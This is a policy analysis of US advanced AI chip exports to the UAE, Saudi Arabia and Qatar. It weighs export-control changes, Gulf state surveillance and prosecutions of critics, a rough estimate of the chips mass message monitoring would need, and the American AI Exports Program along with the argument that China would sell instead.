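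Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called some of the criticism "inaccurate" and argued that the July rule would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). Core42 has an obvious interest in making this argument, but it also has a reason to behave well at least until April, because it needs BIS to renew its approval.

### Changes since July

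In November 2026 BIS closed part of the gap by requiring a licence to export advanced chips to any data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China or another embargoed country, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Because the July rule left controls on particular uses in place, the new requirement should also apply to G42 and to American companies in the UAE. How much it restrains them will depend on what BIS treats as significant. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that exports to five more countries now need licences. Morrison Foerster lists them as Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

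A little over four months after the July rule took effect, BIS restored some control over Chinese customers of data centres in the UAE, but nobody in the administration is known to have proposed an equivalent control on Emirati agencies.

Emirati officials reportedly promised that G42 would become an American company with mostly American investors. According to The Next Web, Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake. G42 had already built monitoring to American specifications into its own data centres in February 2026. The Next Web argues that export control now depends on who owns the company holding the chips, and that each Emirati concession has secured only temporary permission.

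American owners would probably give Washington more access to G42's records and make secret sales to China riskier. It is much less clear that they would protect Emirati citizens, because an American-owned G42 could still work for Emirati agencies, which can also buy chips directly.

Exports of American AI chips to Saudi Arabia still need licences. Just Security expects Israel, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states to seek the same treatment as the UAE, and doubts that a rule favouring one partner over the others can last. Neither Israel nor Saudi Arabia is publicly known to have made a formal request. If both received the same treatment, Washington would no longer review exports case by case for the three governments that matter most to it in a confrontation with Iran.

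Congress may instead push for tighter controls. Hancock reports that Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer urged Congress to pass several bills tightening chip controls, and that the Republican chair of the House committee on China wanted such controls in the annual defence bill. Their case gained attention after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 amid questions about security, although the company reinstated him within two weeks. Democrats won both houses of Congress that month and take control in January 2027. However, Congress does not issue export licences, so reversing the July rule would require a law, probably with the president's signature.

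### War and the cost of Gulf data centres

The war that helped the UAE get easier access to chips has also made them harder to use there. Early in the war, Iran attacked data centres in the UAE and Bahrain from the air, according to Just Security. Iran's Revolutionary Guards published a video threatening the Stargate UAE campus. When Just Security assessed the damage in July, Amazon's servers in both countries had been offline since early March, and Iranian missiles had just hit the company's Bahrain sites again after a ceasefire collapsed.

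Before the war, the Gulf attracted data-centre builders mainly with speed, along with cheap energy. Two Just Security contributors had estimated that connecting a 100-megawatt data centre took about 22 months in the UAE and two years in the United States. They assumed three modest costs of war: a six-month delay, a 10 per cent rise in construction costs excluding computers, and yearly insurance equal to 0.5 per cent of the investment. Under these assumptions, returns probably fall below those in the United States.

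The delay alone turns a two-month lead over the United States into a four-month lag. Delays are expensive for a data centre because its chips lose value as newer ones come out, and it earns nothing until it has power. The insurance would cost $20 million a year for a $4 billion data centre.

These figures come from a model, not from company accounts, and the contributors call their assumptions relatively conservative. Satellite images suggested that work on the Stargate campus was continuing despite the fighting. The UAE can also keep building at a loss if it wants the campus for prestige or security, but American companies have less reason to do so. If they built less than planned, G42 and the government would own a larger share of the chips in the country.

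Skilled staff may be harder to replace than servers. Only about 15 per cent of AI workers in the UAE were educated there, compared with more than half in Saudi Arabia and nearly 70 per cent in the United States, according to a workforce report that Just Security cites. The UAE therefore depends on American chips and on foreign-educated workers, many of whom could move to another country in a war.

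Some observers had thought that Gulf governments invested in American AI partly to ensure that the United States would defend them. The war was the first test of that strategy, which fared poorly. Iran attacked the Gulf monarchies in retaliation for American and Israeli strikes, hoping the monarchies would push Washington towards a ceasefire, and American data centres became targets. Gulf investors have meanwhile kept some options outside the United States. MGX increased its investment in a Paris data centre built around the French AI company Mistral, and Saudi Aramco invested in a French quantum computing company.

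### Who depends on whom

The UAE counts as an American client, but its position is very different from Egypt's. The United States gives Egypt about $1.3 billion in military aid a year, while the UAE pays for its chips and has pledged to spend $1.4 trillion in the United States, according to The Edge Singapore. The UAE may not spend all of it, but the pledge gives American officials and companies something to lose if they quarrel with Abu Dhabi.

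President Trump's family also has a direct financial interest. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, chairs both G42 and MGX. In 2025 he backed the purchase of a stake in World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that the families of Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff, founded. Just Security reports that the price was half a billion dollars, and Senator Elizabeth Warren says the stake was 49 per cent.

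MGX then used the company's stablecoin, a digital token meant to be worth one dollar, to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). The issuer of such a token normally keeps the interest on the dollars behind it. At 4 per cent, $2 billion would earn $80 million a year while the tokens stayed in circulation.

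Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee count at least ten policy decisions after the investment that benefited the UAE, including chip sales and arms deals, and raise the possibility of a "pay to play" scheme. Warren called on Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about the July rule.

The order of events is consistent with the accusation but does not prove it. Washington had other reasons to favour the UAE, including the war, and the Biden administration had also let Microsoft invest in G42. G42 missed the October licences and waited until July 2026 for free access, which is odd if the Emiratis had simply bought a change of policy in 2025. Yet a payment could have influenced the outcome without overcoming all the officials who objected. American leverage suffers even if no bargain can be proved, because Emirati leaders may reasonably doubt that a president whose family profits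 from their investment would cut off their chips.

Some of Trump's officials worried about both Gulf states' ties to China. Just Security argues that the administration gave up control over compute, potentially one of its most valuable assets, for very little in return. Defenders can answer that the UAE had already joined the American side in a war, and that the April deadline still gives the United States leverage over G42.

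Soliman told Hancock that the Gulf's arrangements with Nvidia rest on agreements between governments and would outlast a change in the company's leadership. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment expected Nvidia to honour its contracts but to focus more on checking how customers use the chips. Those checks could in principle cover whether customers use the chips to surveil citizens, if Washington asked for that.

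Saudi Arabia looks more like a conventional client because it still needs permission for each purchase, but it is wealthy and has leverage. Its crown prince got Israel to restore a spyware service when Israel wanted to use Saudi airspace, and Washington has similar reasons to keep him friendly. American officials have shown that they can get Gulf companies to remove Chinese equipment, accept monitoring and discuss selling themselves to Americans, but they have not publicly asked either government to release a prisoner in exchange for chips.

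## How the Emirati and Saudi governments use AI on their own people

Both governments were watching their people closely before the chip deals of 2025, using equipment from Israel, China and the United States.

### Cameras and phone hacking in the UAE

Abu Dhabi bought much of its surveillance system from an Israeli businessman when the UAE did not recognise Israel. According to Middle East Eye's *Falcon Eye*, Mati Kochavi's Swiss-based company AGT won a contract worth about $816 million in 2008 to protect the emirate's vital facilities. AGT then worked with two local firms on a camera network for the city. In February 2011, as the Arab uprisings spread, the local firms announced three deals worth $600 million. The announcement did not name AGT, and Middle East Eye connected the company to the project through anonymous sources and a former manager's LinkedIn profile.

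One of those sources said that the network followed everyone from when they left home until they returned. That was probably an exaggeration, but the project was large. Abu Dhabi's monitoring centre officially launched it as Falcon Eye in July 2016 (Zawya, 2016). Two American companies also supplied parts. iHLS reports that the centre uses Cisco's technology, and Milipol's *UAE AI Surveillance Model Moves from Cameras to Command Intelligence* (2026), from the organisers of a security trade fair, names FLIR as the source of the software that combines the video feeds. Some of the cameras recognise faces.

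In May 2016, Dubai's police announced that they would use Huawei's safe city system (Walsh, 2016, *Huawei Safe City Platform Aims to Reduce Dubai Crime*). In 2018 they launched Oyoon, Arabic for "eyes", which sends video from government cameras to a command centre and uses facial recognition to find suspects. In 2019 BuzzFeed News examined hundreds of procurement and regulatory documents and reported that Hikvision, a Chinese company, had supplied Dubai with thousands of cameras. It also reported that the police had sought face-matching software from Japan's NEC and voice recognition software from Nuance, an American company. Dubai also requires private video systems, including those in hotels, to connect to a central system that the police can access.

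Gulf News (2019) quotes a Dubai police officer as saying that facial recognition had helped arrest 319 suspects in the previous year. The figure is a single total, so it is unclear how many of them, if any, were arrested for criticising the government rather than for offences such as theft.

The UAE monitored people's communications with Pegasus and with ventures of its own. The Emirati company DarkMatter ran Project Raven, a programme that employed former American intelligence staff to hack the phones of activists and foreign politicians. Freedom House reports that three of these Americans later paid fines. Another Emirati firm developed ToTok, a messaging app available worldwide, which was a cheaper way to spy than Pegasus because people installed it themselves. Arab Center Washington DC's *The Landscape of Surveillance in the Gulf* reports that app stores removed ToTok in 2019, after a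 New York Times investigation found that it tracked its users' conversations, movements and contacts.

### Twitter, state apps and the data authority in Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia obtained information on its critics by recruiting Twitter employees. In 2019 US prosecutors charged two former employees, Ahmad Abouammo and Ali Alzabarah, with acting as Saudi agents. Prosecutors said Alzabarah had looked up the private data of more than 6,000 accounts in 2015, which could include the email address or phone number behind an anonymous account. Alzabarah left for Saudi Arabia before anyone could arrest him. A jury in San Francisco convicted Abouammo in 2022.

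Abdulrahman al-Sadhan, a Red Crescent worker, ran an anonymous satirical account. Saudi agents arrested him in 2018, and in 2021 a court sentenced him to 20 years in prison. His family believes that the Twitter spies exposed him. The dates are consistent with this, but Saudi Arabia has other ways of identifying anonymous users, including spyware and informers.

The Saudi state also gathers a lot of information through its own apps. Absher, the Interior Ministry's app, handles passports, fines and residence permits. It also let men grant or withdraw permission for their wives and daughters to travel, under rules that Saudi Arabia relaxed in 2019. The Saudi Data and AI Authority, which the government founded in 2019, built Tawakkalna to issue curfew permits during the pandemic, and the app later became a general identity app.

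The authority also writes the country's AI rules. Its 2023 AI Ethics Principles generally forbid using AI for mass surveillance, but Arab Center Washington DC points out that they are not legally binding and that the authority cannot enforce them. Riyadh's municipality has put more than 1,600 AI cameras in parks and squares to detect "unsafe or irregular behavior", and it decides what counts as irregular.

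### Prison sentences for speech

Emirati courts have used private messages as evidence against critics. Ahmed Mansoor, the human rights campaigner whose phone was targeted with Pegasus, was already serving ten years for his posts when prosecutors tried him again, with 52 other people, on charges of running a terrorist organisation. According to Arab Center Washington DC, the evidence against him came from his emails and WhatsApp messages with groups such as Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch. The court sentenced him to another 15 years in 2024, and the Supreme Court upheld the sentence in March 2025.

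The UAE also pursues people abroad. In January 2025 Lebanon handed the poet Abdulrahman al-Qaradawi over to the UAE. He had criticised the Egyptian, Emirati and Saudi governments in an online video. His whereabouts remain secret, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026: United Arab Emirates* (2026).

Saudi prison sentences are often longer than Emirati ones. Freedom House's *Saudi Arabia* reports that a court sentenced a British man to ten years for a post he had deleted, and that the cartoonist Mohammed al-Ghamdi got 23 years, after a secret trial, for cartoons in a Qatari newspaper. In June 2025 Saudi Arabia executed Turki al-Jasser, an online journalist, for treason and terrorism. Between December 2024 and February 2025 the government had released dozens of imprisoned social media users and activists, although some of them could not leave the country.

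Few of these cases required advanced AI. A newspaper cartoonist is easy to find, and a government that has a dissident's phone can read the messages on it. Software that searches millions of accounts would matter more for finding people with few followers, whom the police would otherwise never notice.

### Arrests during the war with Iran

After the war with Iran began in February 2026, all six Gulf monarchies warned people not to spread "rumours" online. Amnesty International's *Gulf States* (2026) records more than 1,000 arrests across the region for expression related to the war.

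The UAE announced at least 375 arrests between 3 March and 8 April. Many of those arrested had filmed or shared videos of missile interceptions or damage, and the authorities accused others of posting fabricated footage or praising Iran. AFP's *Abu Dhabi police arrest more than 350 over footage, disinformation* (2026) attributes the 375 arrests to Abu Dhabi police alone, so the national total was probably higher.

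Saudi Arabia announced no arrests, but Amnesty International found that the kingdom had detained at least three foreigners over posts about the war. Diplomats from their own countries had reported two of them. A journalist in Riyadh told Amnesty that people were too frightened to speak openly, so there may be other unreported cases.

Some police methods were simple. Emirati officers went door to door inspecting phones in areas that drones had hit. In Saudi Arabia, officials searched the phones of workers leaving a dormitory after a strike on a petrochemical plant.

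One case in Dubai suggests more sophisticated surveillance. Police arrested an airline employee who had shared a video of smoke with colleagues in a private WhatsApp group. *Dubai Police Confirm Use of Electronic Surveillance to Monitor Private WhatsApp Messages*, by the campaign group Detained in Dubai, quotes a police report that credits "electronic monitoring operations" with finding the clip. WhatsApp encrypts messages between phones, so the police would have needed access to a member's phone or account, or a member who passed the video on. Free Press Journal notes that nobody has established which it was.

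The crackdown extended to governments without large chip deals. In Bahrain, which has about a sixth of the UAE's population and no comparable chip agreement, human rights groups documented more than 303 arrests by early May, some at protests. Kuwait tried more than 200 people. Both countries also stripped people of their nationality. Fear of Iran, and of sympathy for Iran at home, explains this pattern better than access to AI does.

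### Changes in repression scores

Freedom House scores internet freedom from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning more freedom. *Freedom on the Net 2021* gave the UAE 27, down from 29 in 2020. The UAE's score reached 30 in 2024 and fell to 28 in 2025 because of the sentences against Mansoor and four others. Saudi Arabia's score fell from 26 in 2020 to 24 in 2021, and was 25 in both 2025 and 2026. Freedom House's broader ratings of political rights and civil liberties for 2025 were also unchanged, at 18 out of 100 for the UAE and 9 for Saudi Arabia.

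These scores would hardly change if surveillance increased, because both countries already get 0 points out of 6 on whether state surveillance of the internet violates privacy. The UAE also has 0 out of 6 on whether people suffer penalties for what they do online, so the wartime arrests cannot lower that score either. V-Dem, the research project whose scores Carter and Carter used to study Huawei's exports, has long put both countries in its lowest category, closed autocracies.

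Other measures of Saudi repression have worsened. Sanad's *Saudi Arabia ranks among the world's five worst countries* (2026) reports that the kingdom fell from 162nd to 176th of 180 countries in Reporters Without Borders' press freedom index. Freedom House counted at least 170 Saudi executions in 2023, 345 in 2024 and 356 in 2025. Many of those executed were foreigners convicted of drug offences, so the rise is a poor measure of how the state treats critics.

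American chips cannot explain most of these changes. The US government first approved sales to G42 and Humain in November 2025, after Saudi executions had doubled and Mansoor had been tried a second time.

### What American technology has done so far

Some American companies have clearly contributed to surveillance or censorship in the Gulf, but not through advanced chips. Besides Cisco and FLIR, the best-documented case is Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026, the UAE asked Meta to restrict 18 accounts over their reporting on the conflict. Meta found that the posts did not break its rules but restricted them anyway, according to Amnesty International. In April, it restricted or removed content after Saudi Arabia complained about 144 accounts and pages, partly over political satire.

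The restrictions also affect groups that document repression. CPJ's *Criminalizing Truth* (2026) reports that Meta hid the accounts of ALQST, a Saudi human rights organisation, from users in the two countries. Twelve human rights organisations wrote a protest letter in May, according to CIVICUS Monitor.

Warnings about the chips themselves are mostly predictions. *Silicon Sandstorms*, a 2025 article from the British defence research institute RUSI, argued that Gulf governments could use the new data centres for surveillance. *US-Saudi AI Deal and the Dangers of AI Surveillance in Saudi Arabia*, from the Gulf human rights campaign group ADHRB, went further, stating that the Saudi authorities would "undoubtedly" use their growing expertise to suppress dissent. Neither describes a case of this happening, and both appeared soon after the deals of May 2025, before Humain had received its licence.

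Very few people can find out how the two governments use AI on their own people, because a model that reads intercepted messages in a data centre leaves no traces on victims' phones, unlike the Pegasus spyware. G42 and Humain could check their own records, and American cloud companies could see which services an Emirati or Saudi agency rents. US officials could demand such records as a condition of a licence, or of renewing G42's approval in April 2027. An employee could leak them, at considerable personal risk in either country.

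Leaked documents and interviews have exposed such use elsewhere. In August 2025 the Guardian and two partner publications revealed that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft had reviewed its work for the Israeli military earlier that year and found no evidence that anyone used its technology to harm people in Gaza.

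### How many chips mass surveillance would need

A rough calculation can show whether a chip shortage has been holding these governments back, by comparing the number of chips they need with the 35,000 that G42 and Humain may each buy.

Officials have published camera counts for four emirates. Dubai's ruler said in 2021 that the city had more than 300,000 cameras, according to Gulf Business (2021). Khaleej Times reports 301,798 in Abu Dhabi, on the premises of about 7,000 organisations. Sharjah has 172,544, as Ali reported in Gulf News, and Virgin Radio Dubai's *RAK installs more than 130,000 CCTV cameras to bolster security* gives 135,780 for Ras Al Khaimah. The total is about 910,000, or roughly one for every ten residents, though the counts come from different years. Many of the cameras probably do not send live video to the police, so a system that checked every face on all of them would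 be an extreme case.

Nvidia said one H100 chip, from the generation before those it is now selling to the Gulf, could decode between 170 and 340 high-definition video streams at once, depending on the format. Finding and matching faces takes additional processing. If one chip can handle 100 cameras, the whole network needs about 9,100 chips, a quarter of the number G42's licence allows.

Meta said in 2020 that WhatsApp carried about 100 billion messages a day. It had about 2 billion users, so the average was 50 messages each. At that rate, the UAE's 9.4 million residents would send about 470 million messages a day, and Saudi Arabia's 36.4 million would send about 1.8 billion.

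Language models process text as tokens, which are short words or parts of words. Suppose each message takes 100 tokens, including the instructions and the model's verdict. In 2025 benchmark tests, one of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips produced about 10,000 tokens a second with a medium-sized model. Real systems are less efficient, so the calculation assumes 1,000. The UAE would need to process 47 billion tokens a day, or about 550,000 a second, which would take about 550 chips.

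The table also shows two uses that need more computing power. In the first, the model rereads the recent conversation with each message, using 1,000 tokens each time. In the second, an AI agent processes a million tokens a day for every resident, checking their messages against their movements, purchases and contacts. The percentages are shares of 35,000 chips.

| Task | Chips for the UAE | Chips for Saudi Arabia |
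|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition on 910,000 cameras | 9,100 (26%) | no national camera count |
| Reading every message once | 550 (1.6%) | 2,100 (6%) |
| Reading every message with its context | 5,500 (16%) | 21,000 (60%) |
| A million tokens a day on each resident | 109,000 (312%) | 421,000 (1,204%) |

The assumptions could easily be several times too high or too low. At the benchmark speed, every figure for language models would be a tenth as large. But the estimate for simply reading messages is so far below 35,000 that even a large error would not change the conclusion.

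Dubai was already using facial recognition in 2018, without these chips, and cameras and older chips can do much of the processing. The American chips could make a national system easier to run, but the police already had the software, cameras and command centres.

Language models change more because they could replace human readers. Earlier software could search for forbidden words, but it was bad at sarcasm, dialect and hints. At five seconds per message, it would take about 82,000 officers working eight-hour shifts to read every message sent in the UAE each day, while a language model could do it on a few hundred chips.

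The main obstacle is access to the messages. WhatsApp encrypts them, so a government cannot read them just by adding chips. It can get text from infected or seized phones, public posts, ordinary text messages that pass through telephone companies, or an app like ToTok. Spyware and state apps therefore limit what a government can read, while compute determines how closely it can analyze the text it has. A government that persuaded most residents to use a messaging app it controlled would need only a small part of the licensed chips to analyze their messages.

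A larger supply of chips would matter for the last row of the table. At the assumed speed, agents that investigate every resident would need far more than 35,000 chips. The campus planned in Abu Dhabi would have room for that many, although American companies would control much of it.

False alarms would be a problem, as in a search for coup plotters. If a model wrongly flagged one message in a thousand, it would produce about 470,000 false alarms a day in the UAE. Officers could ignore all but the most alarming messages, or let the model investigate further. That further work is one reason a security service might want many more chips than it needs for a first reading.

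### Civilian uses and public support

Both governments have ordinary reasons to want AI. The first phase of the Saudi strategy covers education, health care, energy, transport and government services. SMEX is worried about surveillance, but it points out that Western models often misunderstand Arabic and that models trained in the region could serve people there better in hospitals and schools. Models that understand Gulf dialects would help doctors, but they would also help police read intercepted messages.

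The governments also use the camera networks for ordinary police work, such as finding stolen cars, catching drivers who break traffic rules and directing ambulances. Dubai has police stations without officers, where people can report a crime or pay a fine at any hour.

Many residents plausibly approve of the cameras. The UAE attracts millions of foreigners partly because its cities are safe, and people who never discuss politics may feel they have little to fear from a camera. Ali reports that 99.7 per cent of Sharjah's residents feel safer because of the emirate's cameras. However, this near-unanimous result is weak evidence of what residents think, because the law forbids harming the state's reputation and most residents are foreigners, whom the government can deport.

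Independent surveys are of limited help. Toukan cites Arab Barometer opinion polls showing that support for authoritarian government has grown in the region since the Arab Spring, but the polls have mostly taken place in Arab countries other than the UAE and Saudi Arabia. The questions are also about forms of government, and people who prefer a strong ruler may still not want that ruler to read their messages.

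### What suppliers forbid, and whether they can enforce it

Companies' promises often depend on local law. When BuzzFeed News asked about sales in Dubai in 2019, IBM said it checked whether its work was consistent with its values and American and local laws. SenseTime, a Chinese facial recognition company, and BriefCam, an Israeli one, also referred to the law. But Emirati law makes it a crime to publish information that harms the state's reputation, so a policeman who used their software to find a critic could be acting legally. Meta used the same reasoning for its restrictions in 2026.

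A company can also refuse to sell a product at all. IBM, which had hoped to sell video analysis software to the Emirati police, told Congress in 2020 that it would stop offering general-purpose facial recognition. Such a rule is easy to enforce, but it does not affect other sellers. Hikvision later built a system with facial recognition for a property developer in Ajman, another emirate. The system runs on 40,000 cameras, according to Biometric Update.

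Companies that run AI models on their own servers have more control over how they are used, because they can see what customers ask. In late 2025, OpenAI's rules barred police from using its models to identify people in public places in real time, and barred anyone from using them to monitor individuals without their authorisation. In February 2025 it closed accounts, probably operated from China, that had used ChatGPT to work on a tool for finding protests on social media. The tool appeared to run on other companies' models, whose weights anyone can download, so closing the accounts did not disable it.

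Emirati and Saudi agencies do not need OpenAI's models. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute publishes its own models, and the Saudi data authority developed an Arabic model called ALLaM. An agency can run one of these, or a downloaded Chinese or American model, on chips it owns or rents from G42, without the developer's knowledge.

A cloud provider can cut off a government customer if it learns of abuse and is willing to act. After the Guardian's report, Microsoft reviewed its business records, without reading the stored calls, and in September 2025 withdrew some services from the Israeli unit. The Guardian's sources said the unit had moved the recordings elsewhere by then. Microsoft also has data centres in the UAE, and an agency there that feared a similar review could use G42, whose chairman is the country's national security adviser.

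## The American AI Exports Program and the argument that China would sell instead

An agency that loses one AI supplier can often find another. American officials therefore argue that if American companies don't sell, Chinese companies will get the business and the influence that comes with it. The American AI Exports Program, which President Trump ordered in July 2025, is based on this reasoning. One aim of the order is to reduce foreign dependence on AI "developed by our adversaries".

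### What the programme offers

The programme invites groups of companies, called consortia, to assemble packages that American diplomats can then offer to foreign governments and businesses. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets out the rules. The agency, which is part of the Commerce Department, requires each package to cover five layers:

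1. chips, servers, storage, cloud services and networking
2. systems that prepare and label data
3. AI models
4. security for the models and systems
5. applications for particular uses

To the order's examples of uses, such as health care, the call for proposals added finance, law, defence and government administration.

An American company must lead each consortium. Normally at least 51 per cent of the hardware, by value, must be American, and Americans must own at least 51 per cent of any company whose models are in the package. Companies from "countries of concern", a legal category for adversaries such as China, cannot take part. In exceptional cases a foreign company may supply the hardware or the models in a package for its own country. So in principle, a state-backed company such as Saudi Arabia's Humain could join a package that American diplomats promote in Riyadh.

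The Commerce Secretary chooses the packages after consulting the Departments of State, War (formerly Defense) and Energy and the White House science office. A chosen package can get introductions to foreign officials, priority in export licensing and referrals for public finance. For that finance, the order lists loans, loan guarantees, equity investments, feasibility studies and political risk insurance, which pays investors if, for example, a government seizes their project.

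The public money is small compared with what the industry spends. According to IFP, a Washington think tank, the two main lenders have about $305 billion to commit over six years, which must also cover projects unrelated to AI. Spread evenly, that is about $51 billion a year, or 8 per cent of the $650 billion that IFP expects the largest American cloud companies to invest in AI in 2026. Public finance might determine whether a data centre gets built in a poor country, but Gulf governments can pay for their own.

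The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps of the American AI Exports* (2026) reports that companies had submitted 78 applications by the deadline at the end of June 2026. In November the department approved the first 33, and by then it was calling the scheme the American SI Exports Program, for "Super Intelligence". *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes one of them. Salesforce, a business software company, offers its own cloud architecture on American infrastructure, data management software, and AI agents that run on its own and other companies' models. A foreign ministry that bought this package would be renting services and might never own a chip. On 30 November a further phase opened for companies with a particular deal in view, which need to supply only the layers the buyer wants.

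### Approved buyers and how they govern

The November list names sellers, while the known Gulf buyers got their chips through separate agreements. Besides G42, Humain and the agencies that the July 2026 rule covers, these buyers now include Qatar, a monarchy that hosts the largest American air base in the Middle East. On 23 November the Commerce Department (2026) agreed to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar through 2028. Up to 200,000 would go to American companies' data centres there. The other 100,000, nearly three times what G42's first licence allowed, would go to QAI, the national AI company. QAI's third of the total is also a larger share than the fifth that G42 would have had under the draft Emirati agreement of 2025.

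The conditions on the Qatari sale cover physical and remote access to the chips and checks on customers' identities. The department announced no condition on how the Qatari government may use the chips.

The exports programme has no such test either. Officials consider whether a package follows the programme's rules, advances the order's aims, protects national security and meets cybersecurity standards. National security covers "end-use" and "end-user" risks, and an official could stretch those words to include a secret police force. But consortia do not have to name a buyer when they apply, so officials usually have no government to assess at that stage. Any question about repression would have to wait until someone applies for an export licence, if the sale needs one, or for a loan. American law lets the Export-Import Bank refuse credit over human rights only if the president determines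 that refusing would clearly advance American policy.

### Critics and officials

The best-known criticism of the programme concerns its effectiveness against China. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) object that the government has not said which countries matter most, has published only vague criteria, and does not ask whether a deal would happen without its help. As a result, they argue, it may approve deals that companies would have made anyway. They want it to concentrate on "swing states", which could side with either Washington or Beijing, and on uses that would be costly to move to another supplier.

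They accept that this is a hard choice. Deals that need government help are the most likely to fail commercially, and the governments that most want to buy from both sides are in the markets where China competes. IFP cites a warning example from Kenya, where a one-gigawatt data centre planned by Microsoft and G42 has reportedly stalled.

The call for proposals does a little to address the objection. It says a proposal will generally have a stronger case where American involvement could sway a buyer choosing between American and adversaries' technology. But this is only a preference, and officials may approve a package for any market.

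No official is known to have answered Winter-Levy and Tawil directly. A month after their essay appeared, David Fogel, a Commerce official, defended the programme by citing demand from industry. He said applications were three times higher than expected and that "this is a race America has to win", according to the news agency report *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). Many applications show that companies want the government's help, but Winter-Levy and Tawil asked whether they need it. Officials quoted in the report also worried that they had too few staff for the work.

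If the administration took the critics' advice, more public money might reach repressive governments. IFP recommends spending less effort on the Gulf, where American companies are already strong, and more on contested markets such as Brazil, Indonesia and Egypt. Egypt's government has received American military aid for decades despite its human rights record, and AI finance would add another kind of support. As safeguards, IFP and Winter-Levy and Tawil recommend customer checks, cybersecurity and measures against smuggling, which would protect American chips from China but do little to protect Egyptian journalists from their government.

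### What China can sell

Advanced AI chips are China's weakest product. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, and that most or all of them would go to customers in China. Output has probably risen since, but Winter-Levy and Tawil still describe a chip shortage as limiting China's exports in 2026. By comparison, Qatar alone may now buy 300,000 American chips over a little more than two years.

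In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei was offering a few thousand older AI chips to buyers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, and had not yet closed a deal. IFP thinks China can compete in smaller markets by bundling a modest number of chips with other infrastructure. Huawei already sells networks and "safe city" surveillance systems in many of these countries, so it is well placed to do this.

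Chinese models are much easier to get, because companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek publish the weights of many of their models. In 2025 Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, was running a DeepSeek model in its own data centre. Chinese companies also rent out cloud computing in the region. Alibaba has had a data centre in Dubai since 2016, and Huawei opened cloud centres in Riyadh in 2023 and Cairo in 2024.

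China adds diplomacy to these products. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and offered Shanghai as its headquarters. At the United Nations, China and Zambia lead a group of countries that promotes AI training and infrastructure in the developing world. These bodies cannot supply chips, but governments can discuss AI in them and are unlikely to be asked about their political prisoners.

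### The substitution argument step by step

The claim that refusing a sale does no good because China would supply the same thing is the substitution argument. Used to justify sales to a repressive government, it depends on three conditions:

1. A rival has a comparable product and can deliver it.
2. The buyer would accept it.
3. The American supplier would keep some leverage after the sale that the rival would lack or would not use.

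If China offers a comparable product and the buyer is willing to take it, an American refusal to sell achieves little. But that doesn't show that an American sale does any good, since the buyer's police would be equally well equipped either way. The buyer's citizens have a reason to prefer an American supplier only if the sale gives the United States leverage over their government.

The argument also weakens as a rival sale becomes less likely or the rival product less capable. Suppose that a buyer whom Washington refuses has a 70 per cent chance of getting a rival product that works 80 per cent as well. On average, the buyer would get 56 per cent of what the American product would have provided, so the refusal prevents the other 44 per cent. A refusal can therefore be worthwhile even when the buyer will probably go elsewhere.

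#### A comparable product

Buyers can find comparable products for some goods more easily than for others. Chinese companies had sold surveillance AI to 83 of the 100 largest economies by 2021, and Dubai's police have dealt with Chinese, Japanese and American suppliers of cameras and recognition software. An American ban on selling such systems to Dubai would change little except which company supplied the software. Open models are even easier to obtain, because downloading them requires no government approval.

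Only American companies can yet supply advanced chips on the scale that Gulf governments want, and some supporters of exports base their case on this. Leicht argues in *Making American AI Export Promotion Work* that the United States should hurry to win customers while China is still increasing its production and before its products mature. This is a sound commercial argument, but it implies that a country refused American chips today could not simply replace them with Chinese ones. The argument that China would sell instead will become stronger as Chinese chip output grows.

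The most capable American models fall in between. A government cannot download them, because their developers keep the weights private, and Chinese open models are less capable. That difference may matter a lot to a research hospital or a software company, but an open model is probably good enough for a police force that wants to sort text messages by political opinion.

By the rough estimate for the UAE, about 550 American chips could read every message sent in the country once. Even if Huawei's older chips did only a quarter as much work, about 2,200 would be enough, which is within the range Huawei was reportedly offering. Refusing American chips would therefore hold back the Gulf's plans to become a centre of AI development much more than it would hold back basic surveillance.

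#### A willing buyer

Governments generally want to buy from both sides. Aramco, for example, used DeepSeek while Saudi Arabia was seeking Nvidia chips. IFP writes that most countries want American technology "but not American dependency", and that many see long-term partnerships as coercive.

A government that wants both American and Chinese technology will not necessarily accept China's product as a replacement for the American one. G42 gave up its Huawei equipment to get American investment and chips, which suggests that it valued them more than anything Huawei could offer. But if Washington refused a buyer that had already made such a concession, the buyer might conclude that depending on Washington was a mistake and pay more for Chinese equipment to avoid repeating it.

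Buyers also have suppliers outside the United States and China. Gulf investors have put money into French technology, including the Paris data centre built around Mistral. Mistral publishes some of its models, so Gulf governments could replace American models with French ones. But Nvidia is a partner in the Paris project, which therefore still relies on American chips. The French option weakens the claim that a buyer refused by the United States must turn to China, and it also gives buyers another way around American conditions on models.

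#### Leverage after the sale

The argument that China would sell instead is in some tension with the idea that exports give the United States leverage. If a buyer can easily get the same product from China, threatening to withhold the American one is as useless as refusing the sale, at least at the moment of purchase.

Supporters can answer that once a ministry has trained its staff on an American cloud service and moved its records there, leaving is expensive, even if choosing a Chinese service at the start would have been easy. IFP calls this "stickiness". It recommends exporting cloud services run by American companies rather than selling chips outright, because the operator can check customers' identities, see general patterns of use and cut off access. IFP says a seller can no longer monitor or control chips once they cross the border.

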